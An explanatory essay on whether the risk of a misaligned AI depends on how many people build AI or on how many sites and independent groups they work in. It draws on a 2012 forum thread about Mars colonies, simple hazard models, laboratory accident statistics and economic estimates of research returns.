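# Does the risk from AI depend on how many people build it or on how many places they build it in?

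## What is being compared, and where did the question arise?

People who worry about dangerous AI disagree about what makes someone more likely to build it. Some think the risk depends on how many people work on AI, because more researchers and engineers mean more chances of a catastrophic result, wherever they work. Others think the risk also depends on how the work is distributed, and that spreading the same number of people over many distant places adds danger. A government that takes the first view would try to slow the growth of the field, while one that takes the second might leave the field's size alone and try to keep the work in a few places it can watch, or with a few organisations it can bargain with.

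The AI in question is an *unfriendly AI*, meaning one that is powerful enough to do catastrophic harm and has goals that conflict with human interests. The term comes from older internet forums, and most researchers now say "misaligned AI". "Unfriendly" describes the AI's goals and does not imply malice. An AI whose only aim was to build as many cars as possible would be unfriendly if it were capable enough and people stood in the way of more cars. *AGI*, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. An AGI may or may not be unfriendly, and much of the dispute depends on that distinction.

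### The exchange of November 2012

The shortest version of the dispute is in an online argument about Mars. File 770's *Want To Be A Martian?* reports that Elon Musk, the founder of the rocket company SpaceX, promoted a plan for a Martian colony at the Royal Aeronautical Society on 16 November 2012. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Wanted* (2012), the plan was to send 80,000 colonists at about $500,000 a ticket, once SpaceX had designed a rapidly reusable rocket that could land vertically.

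A week later, on 23 November, a user called Kawoomba started a thread titled "Musk, Mars and x-risk" on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and the long-term dangers of AI. It drew 65 comments, according to GreaterWrong (2012), an alternative site for reading the forum. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, a threat of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Kawoomba thought a second planet would insure humanity against several such threats and should reduce the risk from unfriendly AI at least somewhat.

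Other users objected to the part about AI. One replied that if Musk could get to Mars, an unfriendly AI could get there easily. Another argued that even if cheap spaceflight came centuries before AI, an unfriendly AI could catch up with the settlements, because it could survive higher accelerations than people can and reproduce faster before sending out new missions. The same commenter added that more human settlements would most likely raise the chance that someone, somewhere, builds an unfriendly AI. On this reasoning, the colony meant as insurance could increase the risk.

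In a very short objection to this last step, the writer did not see the logic, because the chance of someone making AI depends on how many people work on it, not on how many places they could do so in.

Read literally, this is a strong claim, because it means that the chance depends only on the number of people and not on how they are arranged. Spreading the world's AI researchers out or putting them all in one building would leave the chance unchanged. A single convincing case in which rearranging the same people changes the chance would be enough to refute it. A milder version, in which the number of people matters most and their location matters a little, is much harder to refute. The objection is surely right on one point, which is that a location can affect the risk only through the people, machines or decisions that come with it, so an empty dome on Mars would add no risk.

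### Four answers to the objection

Commenters in the thread suggested several ways settlements might matter after all. They conflated some of these, but they involve different mechanisms, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The simplest reply was that more settlements would mean more people in total, and so more people building AI. The commenter who spelled this out immediately doubted it, because it was debatable whether colonies on Mars would increase the human population on any relevant timescale. The person who made the original claim accepted the mechanism and said the point had been a general one, about a future in which people settle space long before anyone builds AGI. This reply is compatible with the objection. Settlements matter in it only because they might come with more AI researchers, so someone who believed that only the number of people matters could accept all of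 it.

The person who made the original claim then gave a second reason, and this one does contradict the objection. Remote populations are hard to coordinate. A single community on Earth has a better chance of organising its research on AI safety, which includes holding back a system until its builders are confident in it, and of policing those who want to press on regardless. Groups with long travel times between them and "no interplanetary cops" would find both harder. Reaching an agreement to wait and catching those who break it are separate difficulties, and a community could manage the first but not the second. The comment also describes the settlements as both numerous and far apart, and leaves open which of the two causes the problem.

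The same commenter suggested that the settlements might compete. Each might want to deploy its own AI, which it presumes to be safe, before nasty ones arrive from the other planets. Every group can sincerely want a safe outcome and still hurry, because it trusts its own system more than anyone else's. This race requires separate groups that each decide for themselves, but they need not be far apart. Two companies on the same street could fall into it. Distance might make the race worse by keeping each group ignorant of how far along the others are, though the commenter did not claim this.

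The last idea in the thread was that extreme environments may force technology to develop faster. The commenter's examples were the Second World War and *Destination Void*, a novel by Frank Herbert in which the people on a colony ship have to develop an AI to survive their journey. This is the weakest of the four ideas as it stands, because a novel is not evidence and wartime governments put more people and money into research while also putting researchers under pressure, so we can't tell from the war which of these sped up the work. But the idea is coherent, and it counts against the objection because if hardship makes each researcher more productive, the same number of researchers would get to AI sooner in a harsh place than in a comfortable one.

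In a separate discussion on Arbital, a site for explanations and debate, Eric Bruylant took nearly the opposite view from people who expect distance to hurt coordination, and described his credence as about 80% different from everyone else's. He thinks that technological progress speeds up and coordination improves roughly with the density of excellent people working under decent incentives. In his view, a ticket price of half a million dollars would filter the colonists, and they could design their institutions from scratch. If AI arrives late enough for a self-sustaining colony to exist first, he thinks the colony has a good chance of building the first AGI that can repeatedly improve itself.

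Bruylant's argument is awkward for both sides. A colony of 80,000 would have a tiny fraction of Earth's population and presumably far fewer AI researchers, so if it reached AGI first, the raw number of people could not have decided the outcome. He also argues that a remote settlement might be a safer place to build AI. But he is talking about coordination inside one settlement, while the LessWrong commenter was worried about coordination between several. Both could be right, because each colony might coordinate well internally and still fail to reach any agreement with the others. A high ticket price also may not select for caution, since people who pay half a million dollars to move to Mars have shown that they will accept a good deal of risk as well as that they are committed.

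### People, sites and groups

Much of the confusion in the thread comes from the word "settlement". A new settlement adds people, a place, and probably a government or company that makes its own decisions. Arguments from the effects of settlements therefore combine three changes, and separating them requires a few definitions.

*Headcount* is the number of people doing AI research and development. A *site* is a place where that work happens, either an office with researchers in it or a data centre. A *group* is a company, state project or team of any size, with any number of sites, that can decide by itself to build or release a system. A company with offices in London and San Francisco is one group if a single board makes the final decisions for both. A branch office that could build or release a system against the board's wishes would count as a separate group.

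For a fixed amount of work, *dispersion* is how much the work is spread over separate sites, and *fragmentation* is how much it is divided among separate groups.

The same 1,000 researchers could be arranged in different ways. They might all work for one organisation on one campus. The organisation might instead send 100 of them to each of ten cities, while its head office still makes every important decision. Or they might work for ten rival companies of 100 people each, all renting floors in the same building.

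| Arrangement | Headcount | Sites | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One organisation on one campus | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| One organisation in ten cities | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten companies in one building | 1,000 | 1 | 10 |
| Ten companies, each in its own city | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |

Headcount is the same in every row, while the numbers of sites and groups change separately. Headcount can also change on its own. If the organisation on one campus hired another 1,000 people to work there, it would still be one group at one site. So none of the three numbers determines either of the others.

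Anyone who holds the strict version of the objection has to say that all four arrangements carry the same risk. Comparing the organisation on one campus with the organisation in ten cities tests whether dispersion alone matters, since the same board runs both. The ten companies in one building test fragmentation alone. An inspector could visit all ten in an afternoon but would have to persuade ten managements, whereas inspecting the organisation with ten offices would take a lot of travel but involve only one management. The Martian case resembles the last row but adds more people, so it is a poor test of which number matters.

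Counting sites leaves out the distances between them. If the ten companies moved from their shared building into ten buildings on the same street, the number of sites would go from one to ten, but very little else would change. The commenter who worried about remote populations had long travel times in mind, so for that argument distance matters at least as much as the number of sites.

The number of builders and the number of places are separate in principle but linked in practice. An office far enough from headquarters, with slow communication and its own problems to solve, may begin to make its own decisions and become a separate group. Something like this is presumably what people imagine when they picture a Martian colony. In that case, distance raises the risk by creating another decision-maker. A colony that stayed under firm control from Earth would not have the same effect.

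A headcount also treats an engineer racing to finish a more capable model the same as a researcher looking for dangerous flaws in it. If an organisation hired 500 such researchers, its headcount would rise, but the risk might well fall. The objection in the thread, which is about how many people are working on AI, doesn't account for this. It is strongest if the mix of jobs stays roughly constant as the field grows.

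### What "risk" refers to

The two commenters were also discussing different events. The original claim concerned the chance that someone builds an *unfriendly* AI, and the objector answered with a claim about the chance that someone builds *AI*. Both could have been right, because the number of researchers might largely determine when AI arrives, while how they are arranged might largely determine whether it is dangerous.

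In arguments like this one, "risk" can mean at least three things: the chance that anyone ever builds a dangerous system, how soon someone does, or the chance that the first powerful system, rather than a later one, is dangerous.

A hypothetical case shows how the number of groups can affect risk even when the number of people stays the same. Suppose that hurried work would produce an unfriendly AGI in ten years and careful work would produce a safe one in twelve. If all 1,000 researchers belong to one careful organisation, the first AGI arrives in year twelve and is safe. Now suppose the same people are split into separate groups, one of which is in a hurry, and assume for simplicity that the split slows nobody down. The first AGI then arrives in year ten and is unfriendly. The example covers only the first AGI, and even if that one is safe, somebody could still build a dangerous one in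 year thirty.

How much that later system would matter depends on what the first one does before it arrives. Kawoomba noted that a colony with enough warning might create a friendly AI to protect itself. If a safe first system could provide that kind of protection, the order of arrival matters enormously, and a dangerous later system may do little harm. Otherwise, a safe first system only delays the danger, and what matters most is the chance that someone ever builds an unfriendly AI.

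The factors raised in the thread's replies affect different outcomes. Harsh conditions that speed up research would bring the date forward, but would make the result more dangerous only if the builders skipped precautions. Extra population would also bring the date forward if more researchers mean faster progress. Competition affects both the date and the safety of the first system built, because groups save time by cutting their checks short. A failure of policing most directly affects whether anyone ever builds a dangerous system, since a ban or a pause has to hold everywhere for as long as the danger lasts, and would fail if even one group evaded it.

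## How do people and places each enter the probability?

A short formula expresses the claim that only the number of people matters, and adding one term makes it express the rival view. Suppose everyone who works on AI has the same small chance each year of causing somebody to end up with an unfriendly AI. This yearly chance, h, is a *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it has not happened yet.

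Let h be 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000 a year, and let 1,000 people work for ten years. That makes 10,000 person-years, each with a 0.99999 probability of passing safely. If the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 10,000 pass safely is 0.99999^10,000, or about 90.5%. The chance of disaster is therefore about 9.5%.

For N people working for T years, the formula is

P = 1 − exp(−hNT)

where exp(−x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power −x. The repeated multiplication approaches this expression as the slices of time get shorter. In the example hNT is 0.1, and 1 − exp(−0.1) is 9.5%.

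The formula has no term for place, so P stays at 9.5% wherever the 1,000 people work. This is the exact form of the headcount claim, and it assumes that h is the same everywhere and that each person's chance is independent of everyone else's. The values of h and of every other AI hazard below are illustrative, because the event has never happened and nobody could have measured them.

### Adding a hazard for each site

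Now suppose that each site adds some risk of its own, however many people work there. Call this hazard g and the number of sites k:

P = 1 − exp(−(hN + gk)T)

The places counted by k could be offices or settled star systems. The results below are for ten years, with g at 0.001 a year and the other values unchanged.

| People | Sites | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 18.1% |
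| 2,000 | 1 | 18.9% |
| 2,000 | 10 | 25.9% |

Moving the same 1,000 people from one site to ten raises the risk almost as much as hiring another 1,000. This is because g is set to 100 times h, which makes opening a site as dangerous as hiring 100 people. If a site were only as dangerous as one extra person, going from one site to ten would move the risk only from 9.5% to 9.6%. The strict headcount claim holds only if g is exactly zero, but the milder claim, that people matter most, holds as long as g is small compared with h multiplied by the number of people at a typical site.

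For g to be positive, some failures must arise per place rather than per person. Separate management is one candidate source, since each extra management team could approve a dangerous training run or misjudge a system as safe. Another is local error, such as an office setting up its access controls badly or writing a faulty test procedure that all its staff then follow correctly.

The risk from management depends on the number of groups, while the risk from access controls depends mostly on the number of sites. If all of g comes from management, ten companies in one building have a risk of 18.1%, and one organisation with offices in ten cities has a risk of 10.4%. If all of g comes from local equipment and procedures, the two figures are swapped.

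Location can also matter when g is zero, if it changes h. Suppose half of the 1,000 people move to a place with poor supervision, where each of them is three times as likely to cause a disaster. The risk rises from 9.5% to 18.1%, although the headcount is the same. Weighting each person by how dangerous their work is would not make the risk depend on headcount alone, because the weights would depend on where people work.

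### When splitting people up makes them safer

Both formulas assume that each person could cause the disaster alone. Building a large AI system takes many people working together, which changes the calculation a good deal.

Suppose a project needs at least 300 people who pool their work. One team of 1,000 is large enough, and so are three teams of 333. Ten teams of 100 are each too small to build anything dangerous, so the risk falls from 9.5% to zero with the same headcount. This is a counterexample both to the headcount claim and to the claim that dividing the work always adds danger.

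A hard threshold is probably too simple. A smoother version makes a team's hazard proportional to its size raised to some power a. Dividing a fixed number of people into m equal teams multiplies the total hazard by m^(1−a). When a is 1, the division makes no difference, as in the headcount formula. When a is 2, so that doubling a team quadruples its hazard, splitting the 1,000 people into ten teams cuts the risk from 9.5% to 1.0%. When a is 0.5, perhaps because people in big teams get in each other's way, the same split raises the risk to 27.1%.

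So the headcount claim is correct only if a is exactly 1, and there is no obvious reason why it should be. A team here is a group of people who pool their work, wherever they sit. Ten offices that share all their code and results are still one team, so sending people to different cities need not reduce the danger.

### Shared errors

The formulas also assume that disasters occur independently, but separate AI projects often use similar technology. A flaw in a shared method would appear in every project that uses it.

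Suppose five projects each have a 20% chance of ending in catastrophe. If their failures are independent, the chance that at least one fails is 67%. If all five would make exactly the same mistake, the chance is still 20%, so the last four projects add no risk. An intermediate case is more plausible. If there is a 15% chance of a shared flaw that ruins every project, and the rest of each project's 20% comes from its own separate mistakes, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 37%.

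The same correction applies to people. A thousand researchers who learned the same methods and trust the same tests do not make errors independently, so one more researcher may add less than h.

Distance can also matter through correlation, independently of g. Isolated teams may develop their own methods and make their own mistakes, which would raise the chance of at least one catastrophe from 20% towards 67% and lower the chance that all five teams fail from 20% towards about 0.03%. Variety therefore helps if humanity needs only one project to succeed, but does harm if one failure is enough to ruin everything. The second case seems closer to the truth for unfriendly AI, unless a safe system arrives first and can contain the dangerous ones.

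### Risks that are already close to certain

Extra projects also add little risk when disaster is very likely without them. If five independent projects each have an 80% chance of producing a dangerous system, the chance that at least one does so is 99.97%. With four projects it is 99.84%, so the fifth adds only about 0.1 of a percentage point. Such an outcome is usually called *overdetermined*, meaning it has more causes than it needs. When each project's risk is small, an extra project adds nearly its full risk to the total. Five projects at 1% each give a 4.9% chance, and the fifth adds almost a full percentage point of that.

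A slightly more detailed example separates building a powerful system from making it safe. Suppose each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI capable of killing everyone and, if it succeeds, a 10% chance of having made that AI safe. The first such AI determines the outcome, because a safe one would prevent later dangerous ones. With one developer, the chance of catastrophe is 72%. With two it is 86.4%, and with three 89.3%. Even with a thousand developers it could not exceed 90%, because the first system would still have a 10% chance of being safe.

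In this example, removing the third developer lowers the risk by about 3 points. Raising each developer's chance of making a safe system from 10% to 20% lowers it by about 10 points. If these numbers are right, how carefully developers work matters more than how many there are.

The number of developers still matters. In the first example, any one of the five developers could quit and barely change the risk, but if all five quit, the risk would be zero. The arithmetic also assumes that one developer's exit doesn't change what the others do, though it might make it easier for them to agree to stop. It also leaves out timing. In the hazard model, the average wait for the event is one year divided by the total yearly hazard, so doubling the hazard halves the wait even when the event is almost certain to happen eventually.

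### What biology laboratories have recorded

There are no past AI catastrophes from which to estimate h and g. There are records of accidents among biologists who work with dangerous pathogens, and researchers have used them to calculate accident rates both per laboratory and per worker. Catching an infection at work is not much like building an AGI, since one careless person can catch an infection in a second. But both fields have the same problem of working out whether the danger grows with the number of people or the number of places.

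The best-known figures concern laboratories at biosafety level 3 (BSL-3), the strictest level of containment after BSL-4. In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014) estimated the chance that experiments on enhanced influenza viruses would start a pandemic. Their estimate used the rate at which laboratory workers infect themselves, which they took from two sets of American records.

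One set of figures covers BSL-3 laboratories that use *select agents*, the pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates because they could pose a severe threat to health or agriculture. These laboratories had 4 infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% per laboratory-year. The other set covers the BSL-3 laboratories of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which had 3 infections in 634,500 person-hours of work between 1982 and 2003. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about 317 years of full-time work, so the rate is just under 1% per worker-year.

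Lipsitch and Inglesby then multiplied each rate by the chance that an infected worker would set off a global spread, which they put at 5% to 60%. The result was a pandemic risk of 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year, or 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker-year. Their *Erratum for Lipsitch and Inglesby* (2015) corrected the article's death tolls to between 20 million and 1.6 billion but left the risk per laboratory-year unchanged.

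Both divisions are correct, but the two infection rates can't both apply to the same kind of laboratory. At 1% per worker, a laboratory with 40 full-time workers would average 0.4 infections a year. At 0.2% per laboratory, it would average 0.002, or 200 times fewer.

Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out that the laboratory rate is too low partly because they counted infections only in BSL-3 laboratories but had to divide by all registered institutions, including those working at BSL-2 and BSL-4. This explains very little of the gap. According to the 2024 annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates this work, 77% of registered institutions had approval for BSL-3 work. If the share was similar in the earlier period, the correction would raise the rate by only about 30%.

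The definition of a worker probably explains more. *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013) reported that 10,639 people in the US were approved to work with select agents in 2010, and that laboratories reported 11 infections from 2004 to 2010. If the number of approved people stayed about the same over those years, the rate was 0.015% per worker-year, based on roughly 74,500 worker-years. The NIAID rate is more than 60 times higher. NIAID counted hours of work, whereas an approved person may enter the containment area only occasionally. NIAID's records also go back to a much earlier period.

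More recent American counts are similar to the select-agent figures. At the end of 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered institutions and 8,902 approved people. It received 273 reports that year of releases, which are incidents that exposed a worker or let a pathogen past the primary barriers, and none led to illness. Its report for 2023 lists 8,599 people with active security clearances and 215 release reports, with one worker falling ill. Over the two years, there was one illness in about 456 institution-years, or 0.2% per institution per year, and in about 17,500 worker-years, or 0.006% per worker per year.

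The match with the older 0.2% is close but unreliable because it depends on a single case. Unregistered laboratories, such as hospital laboratories that find a dangerous pathogen in a patient's sample, sent 190 of the 273 reports in 2024. If the worker who fell ill in 2023 worked in an unregistered laboratory, the case does not belong in the calculation.

Researchers still estimate the risk of a release by counting laboratories. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by the biosafety researcher Lynn Klotz for the 14 laboratories that, as of 2017, were modifying bird flu viruses to spread between mammals through the air. Klotz put the chance of a release at 0.3% per laboratory per year and the chance of at least one release in five years at 15.8%. At 0.3%, the hazard formula gives 19% for 14 laboratories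 over five years, so 15.8% would need a rate nearer 0.25%. Neither calculation includes the number of people in those laboratories.

That omission matters when the number of laboratories changes. Merler and colleagues counted 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide using data from 2010 and 2011, and Cohen and colleagues give 51 in operation as of 2023. If the hazard per laboratory were constant, the expected number of accidents would have risen by about a third. If the hazard per worker were constant, estimating the rise would require knowing how many people worked in the new laboratories and whether they had moved from the old ones.

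A laboratory can also count how often people enter it, which is a closer measure of the dangerous activity itself. *Safety Report Information*, from the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases (USAMRIID), gives 40,631 entries into its BSL-3 laboratories in 2010 and 34 safety incidents inside them, about one for every 1,200 entries. Counting entries gives more weight to someone who goes in twice a day than to someone who goes in once a month. The nearest equivalent in AI might be the number of large training runs, which could change even if the number of staff and offices did not.

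### Splitting one laboratory in two

The choice between the two rates matters in practice when people move. For example, a laboratory with 40 full-time workers could be split into two laboratories of 20, with the same people doing the same work. The table uses the two rates from Lipsitch and Inglesby, with the worker rate rounded to 1%.

| Arrangement | Expected infections a year at 1% per worker | Expected infections a year at 0.2% per laboratory |
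|---|---|---|
| One laboratory of 40 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Two laboratories of 20 | 0.4 | 0.004 |
| One laboratory of 80 | 0.8 | 0.002 |

Under the worker rate, doubling the staff doubles the infections and the split changes nothing. Under the laboratory rate, these effects are reversed. Neither prediction is very believable in its pure form. It would be odd if 40 extra people never had an accident, or if a second building with its own air filters and manager could never add one.

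National totals can't show whether the risk depends on the number of workers or the number of laboratories. The 4 select-agent infections came from about 2,044 laboratory-years and, by the rough estimate above, 74,500 worker-years. A yearly hazard of about 0.2% per laboratory and nothing per worker would produce 4 infections, but so would about 0.005% per worker and nothing per laboratory, or half of each. Many other combinations fit equally well, because there are two unknown rates and only one total.

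More detailed totals have the same problem if they use only one denominator. Tran, Gauthier and colleagues (2025), in *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024*, found 71 confirmed exposure incidents at 1,052 licensed facilities, or 67.5 per 1,000 licences. The rate for government public health laboratories was 261.9. Those laboratories may be less careful or handle riskier samples, but they may just have more staff per licence.

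A comparison of large and small laboratories with known staff numbers would help. Jacobson, Orlob and Clayton (1985) came close to this in *Infections acquired in clinical laboratories in Utah*. They asked the supervisors of 1,191 laboratory workers about infections from 1978 through 1982. Half of the large laboratories, those with more than 25 employees, reported infections, compared with 12% of the smaller ones. But the small laboratories had 5.0 infections per 1,000 employees each year, while the large ones had 1.5.

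Neither pure model fits both results. If every laboratory carried the same risk, large and small ones should have reported infections equally often. If every worker carried the same risk, the two rates per employee should have been about equal, but the difference was statistically significant. A model with both h and g predicts what Jacobson and colleagues found, that large laboratories have more infections in total but small ones have more per worker, because fewer people share the site's own hazard.

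These results allow rough estimates of both rates. If infections occur independently, the percentages imply that the small laboratories had about 5 employees on average and the large ones about 90. The rates are then about 1.3 infections per 1,000 worker-years and 19 per 1,000 laboratory-years, so each laboratory adds about as much risk as 15 workers. At those rates, splitting a laboratory of 40 into two of 20 would raise the expected infections by about a quarter, compared with no rise if risk depended only on headcount and a doubling if it depended only on the number of laboratories.

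That figure is weak evidence. A model with two unknowns will always fit two results, so the fit does not confirm it. The overall rate of 3 infections per 1,000 employees a year also implies only about 18 cases in the survey. The survey covered ordinary clinical laboratories, where the most common infection was hepatitis B, and its results may not apply to BSL-3 laboratories, with their containment barriers.

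A more basic difficulty is that small laboratories differ from large ones in more than size. Their staff may do different jobs. Jacobson and colleagues found that microbiologists had the highest infection rate, at almost 1% a year, followed by generalists and phlebotomists, who draw blood. A small laboratory presumably relies more on generalists, and it may have older equipment. If so, the type of work and the money available would explain small laboratories' higher rate, and splitting a well-funded laboratory in two would not necessarily reproduce it.

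Reports on the causes of accidents support both a hazard per person and a hazard per place. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Supplementary material for "Human error in high-biocontainment labs"* (2019) attributes 86 of 128 incidents reported to the US National Institutes of Health (67%) to human error, which seems to favour a hazard per person. In the Canadian data for 2024, Tran and colleagues found human factors behind 62% of the exposure incidents, but also problems with written procedures in 38% and with management and oversight in 28%. The percentages overlap because the average incident had more than two causes. When a tired technician makes a slip that a better procedure would have caught, it makes little sense to attribute the accident to the person or the place alone.

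Accidents among workers in the same laboratory aren't independent either. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins*, a review of reports from 2016 to 2022, counts 781 people exposed in 361 incidents, or more than two per incident. Only 25 had a confirmed or suspected infection. A single spill can expose everyone in the room, so the number of people exposed overstates the number of separate accidents.

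Site policy can also change how much harm an infection does. Cohen and colleagues simulated a pathogen like the original strain of the COVID-19 virus, starting with one infected worker in a laboratory of 20 and a surrounding community of 980. Without routine testing, an outbreak of at least 50 infections followed in 42% of runs. Weekly tests that caught 80% of cases at peak sensitivity, with a one-day delay before isolation, cut this to 20%. A laboratory could therefore halve the chance that an infected worker starts such an outbreak without reducing its staff.

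Disagreement about precautions like these can outweigh every other part of the calculation. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, describes an estimate by the virologist Ron Fouchier, who started from the same data as Lipsitch and Inglesby. He allowed for the special precautions in his own bird flu research and put the risk at one pandemic every 33 billion years, while Lipsitch and Inglesby's range works out at one every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Whoever is right, a gap of more than a millionfold makes it hard to defend a single hazard rate for every worker or every laboratory.

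The American register of select-agent laboratories could support a better test than the Utah survey. By the Federal Select Agent Program's 2024 figures, registered federal laboratories had about 90 approved people each on average, while state and local government laboratories had about 15. That is enough variation to estimate separate rates per person and per institution, provided the analysis also accounted for the pathogens each laboratory handles. Infections are too rare for this, but the 83 release reports from registered institutions that year might be enough, especially with several years of data. The annual report breaks down staff, but not releases, by type of institution.

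## Does adding researchers bring powerful AI sooner?

In the headcount formula, the ten-thousandth researcher adds as much danger as the first. Nobody can check that directly for AI, but economists have spent decades measuring how much faster a field advances when more people work in it. Headcount could affect the risk most directly by bringing powerful AI sooner, which may leave less time to make it safe.

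### The idea production function

Economists usually describe research with an *idea production function*, a formula for how quickly technology improves. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, use a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

growth rate of A = θ × A^(−β) × I^λ

Here A is the level of technology, I is the research input (such as the number of researchers), and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent β measures how much harder it gets to find new ideas as knowledge accumulates. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra progress a field gets from extra researchers at any one time.

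For AI, A usually stands for algorithmic efficiency. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Suppose 1,000 researchers would reach some level of AI in ten years. If the number of researchers stays constant, the waiting time in the formula is proportional to 1/I^λ, whatever β is. The table shows the effect of having 2,000 researchers from the start.

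| λ | Speed with twice the researchers | Time to the same level | Researchers needed to halve the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 times | 5.0 years | 2 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.68 times | 5.9 years | 2.5 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | 7.1 years | 4 times as many |
| 0.2 | 1.15 times | 8.7 years | 32 times as many |

The number of people working on AI is already growing quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025. If that continued, doubling the staff now and at every later date would put staffing about 8 to 12 months ahead of where it would otherwise be. Even if λ were 1, the doubling could not bring any milestone forward by more than that, because the enlarged field would reach each staffing level earlier but with less accumulated knowledge.

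### Why λ may be less than 1

One reason is that researchers duplicate each other's work. If two teams discover the same algorithm, they have produced only one algorithm between them. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes" parameter, a term from economics.

Coordination also takes up more time as a team grows. Ten people form 45 pairs who might need to talk to each other, and twenty people form 190. Managers and shared documents make most of those conversations unnecessary, but managing people and writing documents also take time.

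New recruits may also be less able than existing researchers. The share of American workers employed in research has tripled since the 1960s. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, compared people who moved between research and other graduate jobs with people who stayed. Researchers who left had been earning less than those who remained, which suggests that people who only narrowly prefer research to other work are less productive in it than the average researcher. Ekerdt and Wu used this gap and the spread of earnings to estimate that the average ability of American researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017. By this estimate, tripling the share of workers in research raised the ability-weighted share by only about half.

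This may not apply to AI companies. Ekerdt and Wu attribute the fall mainly to the growth of college education, but an AI company that pays enough can hire excellent physicists and programmers from elsewhere. They also expect the effect to fade once the share of people in research stops rising.

### Estimates of λ

Published estimates of λ vary widely. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-analysis, found an average of about 0.2. Estimates tended to be higher in studies that measured research by labour, which is the relevant input here, and there was some evidence of publication bias. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from 0.10 to 0.85, several of which come from equations that relate research effort to patents. Patents are a questionable measure of progress, since a change in the law can alter how many patents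 people file without changing how much they discover.

A more basic problem is that the number of researchers and the level of technology usually rise together. Erdil and colleagues tried to estimate λ for the whole US economy from annual data for 1948 to 2014. The two series had a correlation of 0.974, so the 67 years of data were worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. They estimated λ at 1.33, with a standard error of more than 0.8. They couldn't rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that the number of researchers had no effect.

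The estimate is much clearer for Stockfish, an open-source chess program whose developers test proposed improvements on a shared network of computers. Progress and research input were less closely correlated there, and the estimated return was 0.39, with a standard error of 0.08. But the input was the number of tests per day, so the estimate describes the return to running more experiments and gives little evidence about the return to hiring more people.

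Erdil and colleagues also estimated λ for two branches of AI, using the number of people who had published papers in each as the input. Their central estimate for computer vision was 1.41, with a 90% range from 0.29 to 6.02. For reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, it was 1.48, with a 90% range from 0.27 to 6.65. These results are compatible with almost any view of how headcount affects progress. They also depend heavily on what the researchers assumed beforehand, because each estimate used a single average rate of progress.

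Forecasters have therefore had to choose a value for λ. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses 0.75 and acknowledges that λ is hard to separate from the growing difficulty of finding ideas. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) justifies counting people by suggesting that each scientist produces ideas at a roughly constant rate. That assumption alone would mean a λ of 1, but the paper's model also includes computing resources as an input.

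The evidence is better for the ratio of λ to β. When technology and research input both grow steadily, this ratio equals the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research input. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which gives a ratio of 1. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI.

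The ratio doesn't determine how much a sudden increase in researchers would speed up progress. A field in which λ and β are both 1 can have the same history of steady growth as one in which both are 0.5. If the number of researchers suddenly doubled, progress would immediately become twice as fast in the first field but only 1.41 times as fast in the second.

### Trammell's argument about dividing up research

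All these estimates assume that λ stays constant however many researchers there are. With a λ of 0.5, a million times as many researchers would make progress a thousand times as fast. Phil Trammell, the head of economics at the research organisation Epoch AI, finds this implausible. He argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that standard models leave out the limits on how far people can divide research into useful tasks, work on them at the same time and recombine the results.

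His example is a factory that makes robots. Today's engineers could not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many of them joined the team. They would have to identify possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line might let them test many ideas at once, but without one, extra engineers would end up waiting.

Trammell calls tools of this kind *parallelization technology*. In his model, the effective amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology for using them together. If current tools let a field use 10,000 researchers at once, growing from 5,000 to 10,000 would speed up progress, but growing beyond that would add nothing until somebody improved the tools.

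He sees two such limits in AI research. Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones, so if each round takes a month, twelve rounds take a year no matter how many people work on them. More chips would allow more series of experiments to run side by side, but shortening each series would require something like faster chips. Researchers also have to avoid repeating one another's work, learn from one another's results and fit their findings together.

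These limits matter most if AI systems do the research themselves, because the research force might then be huge. In the usual account, better algorithms allow more AI researchers to run on the same chips, and those researchers find still better algorithms. Trammell shows that the outcome also depends on how fast parallelization technology improves. If it keeps pace with the number of researchers, the usual account holds. If it improves faster than AI technology in general but more slowly than the research force grows, progress still accelerates without limit, but takes longer to do so. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but the rate won't keep rising.

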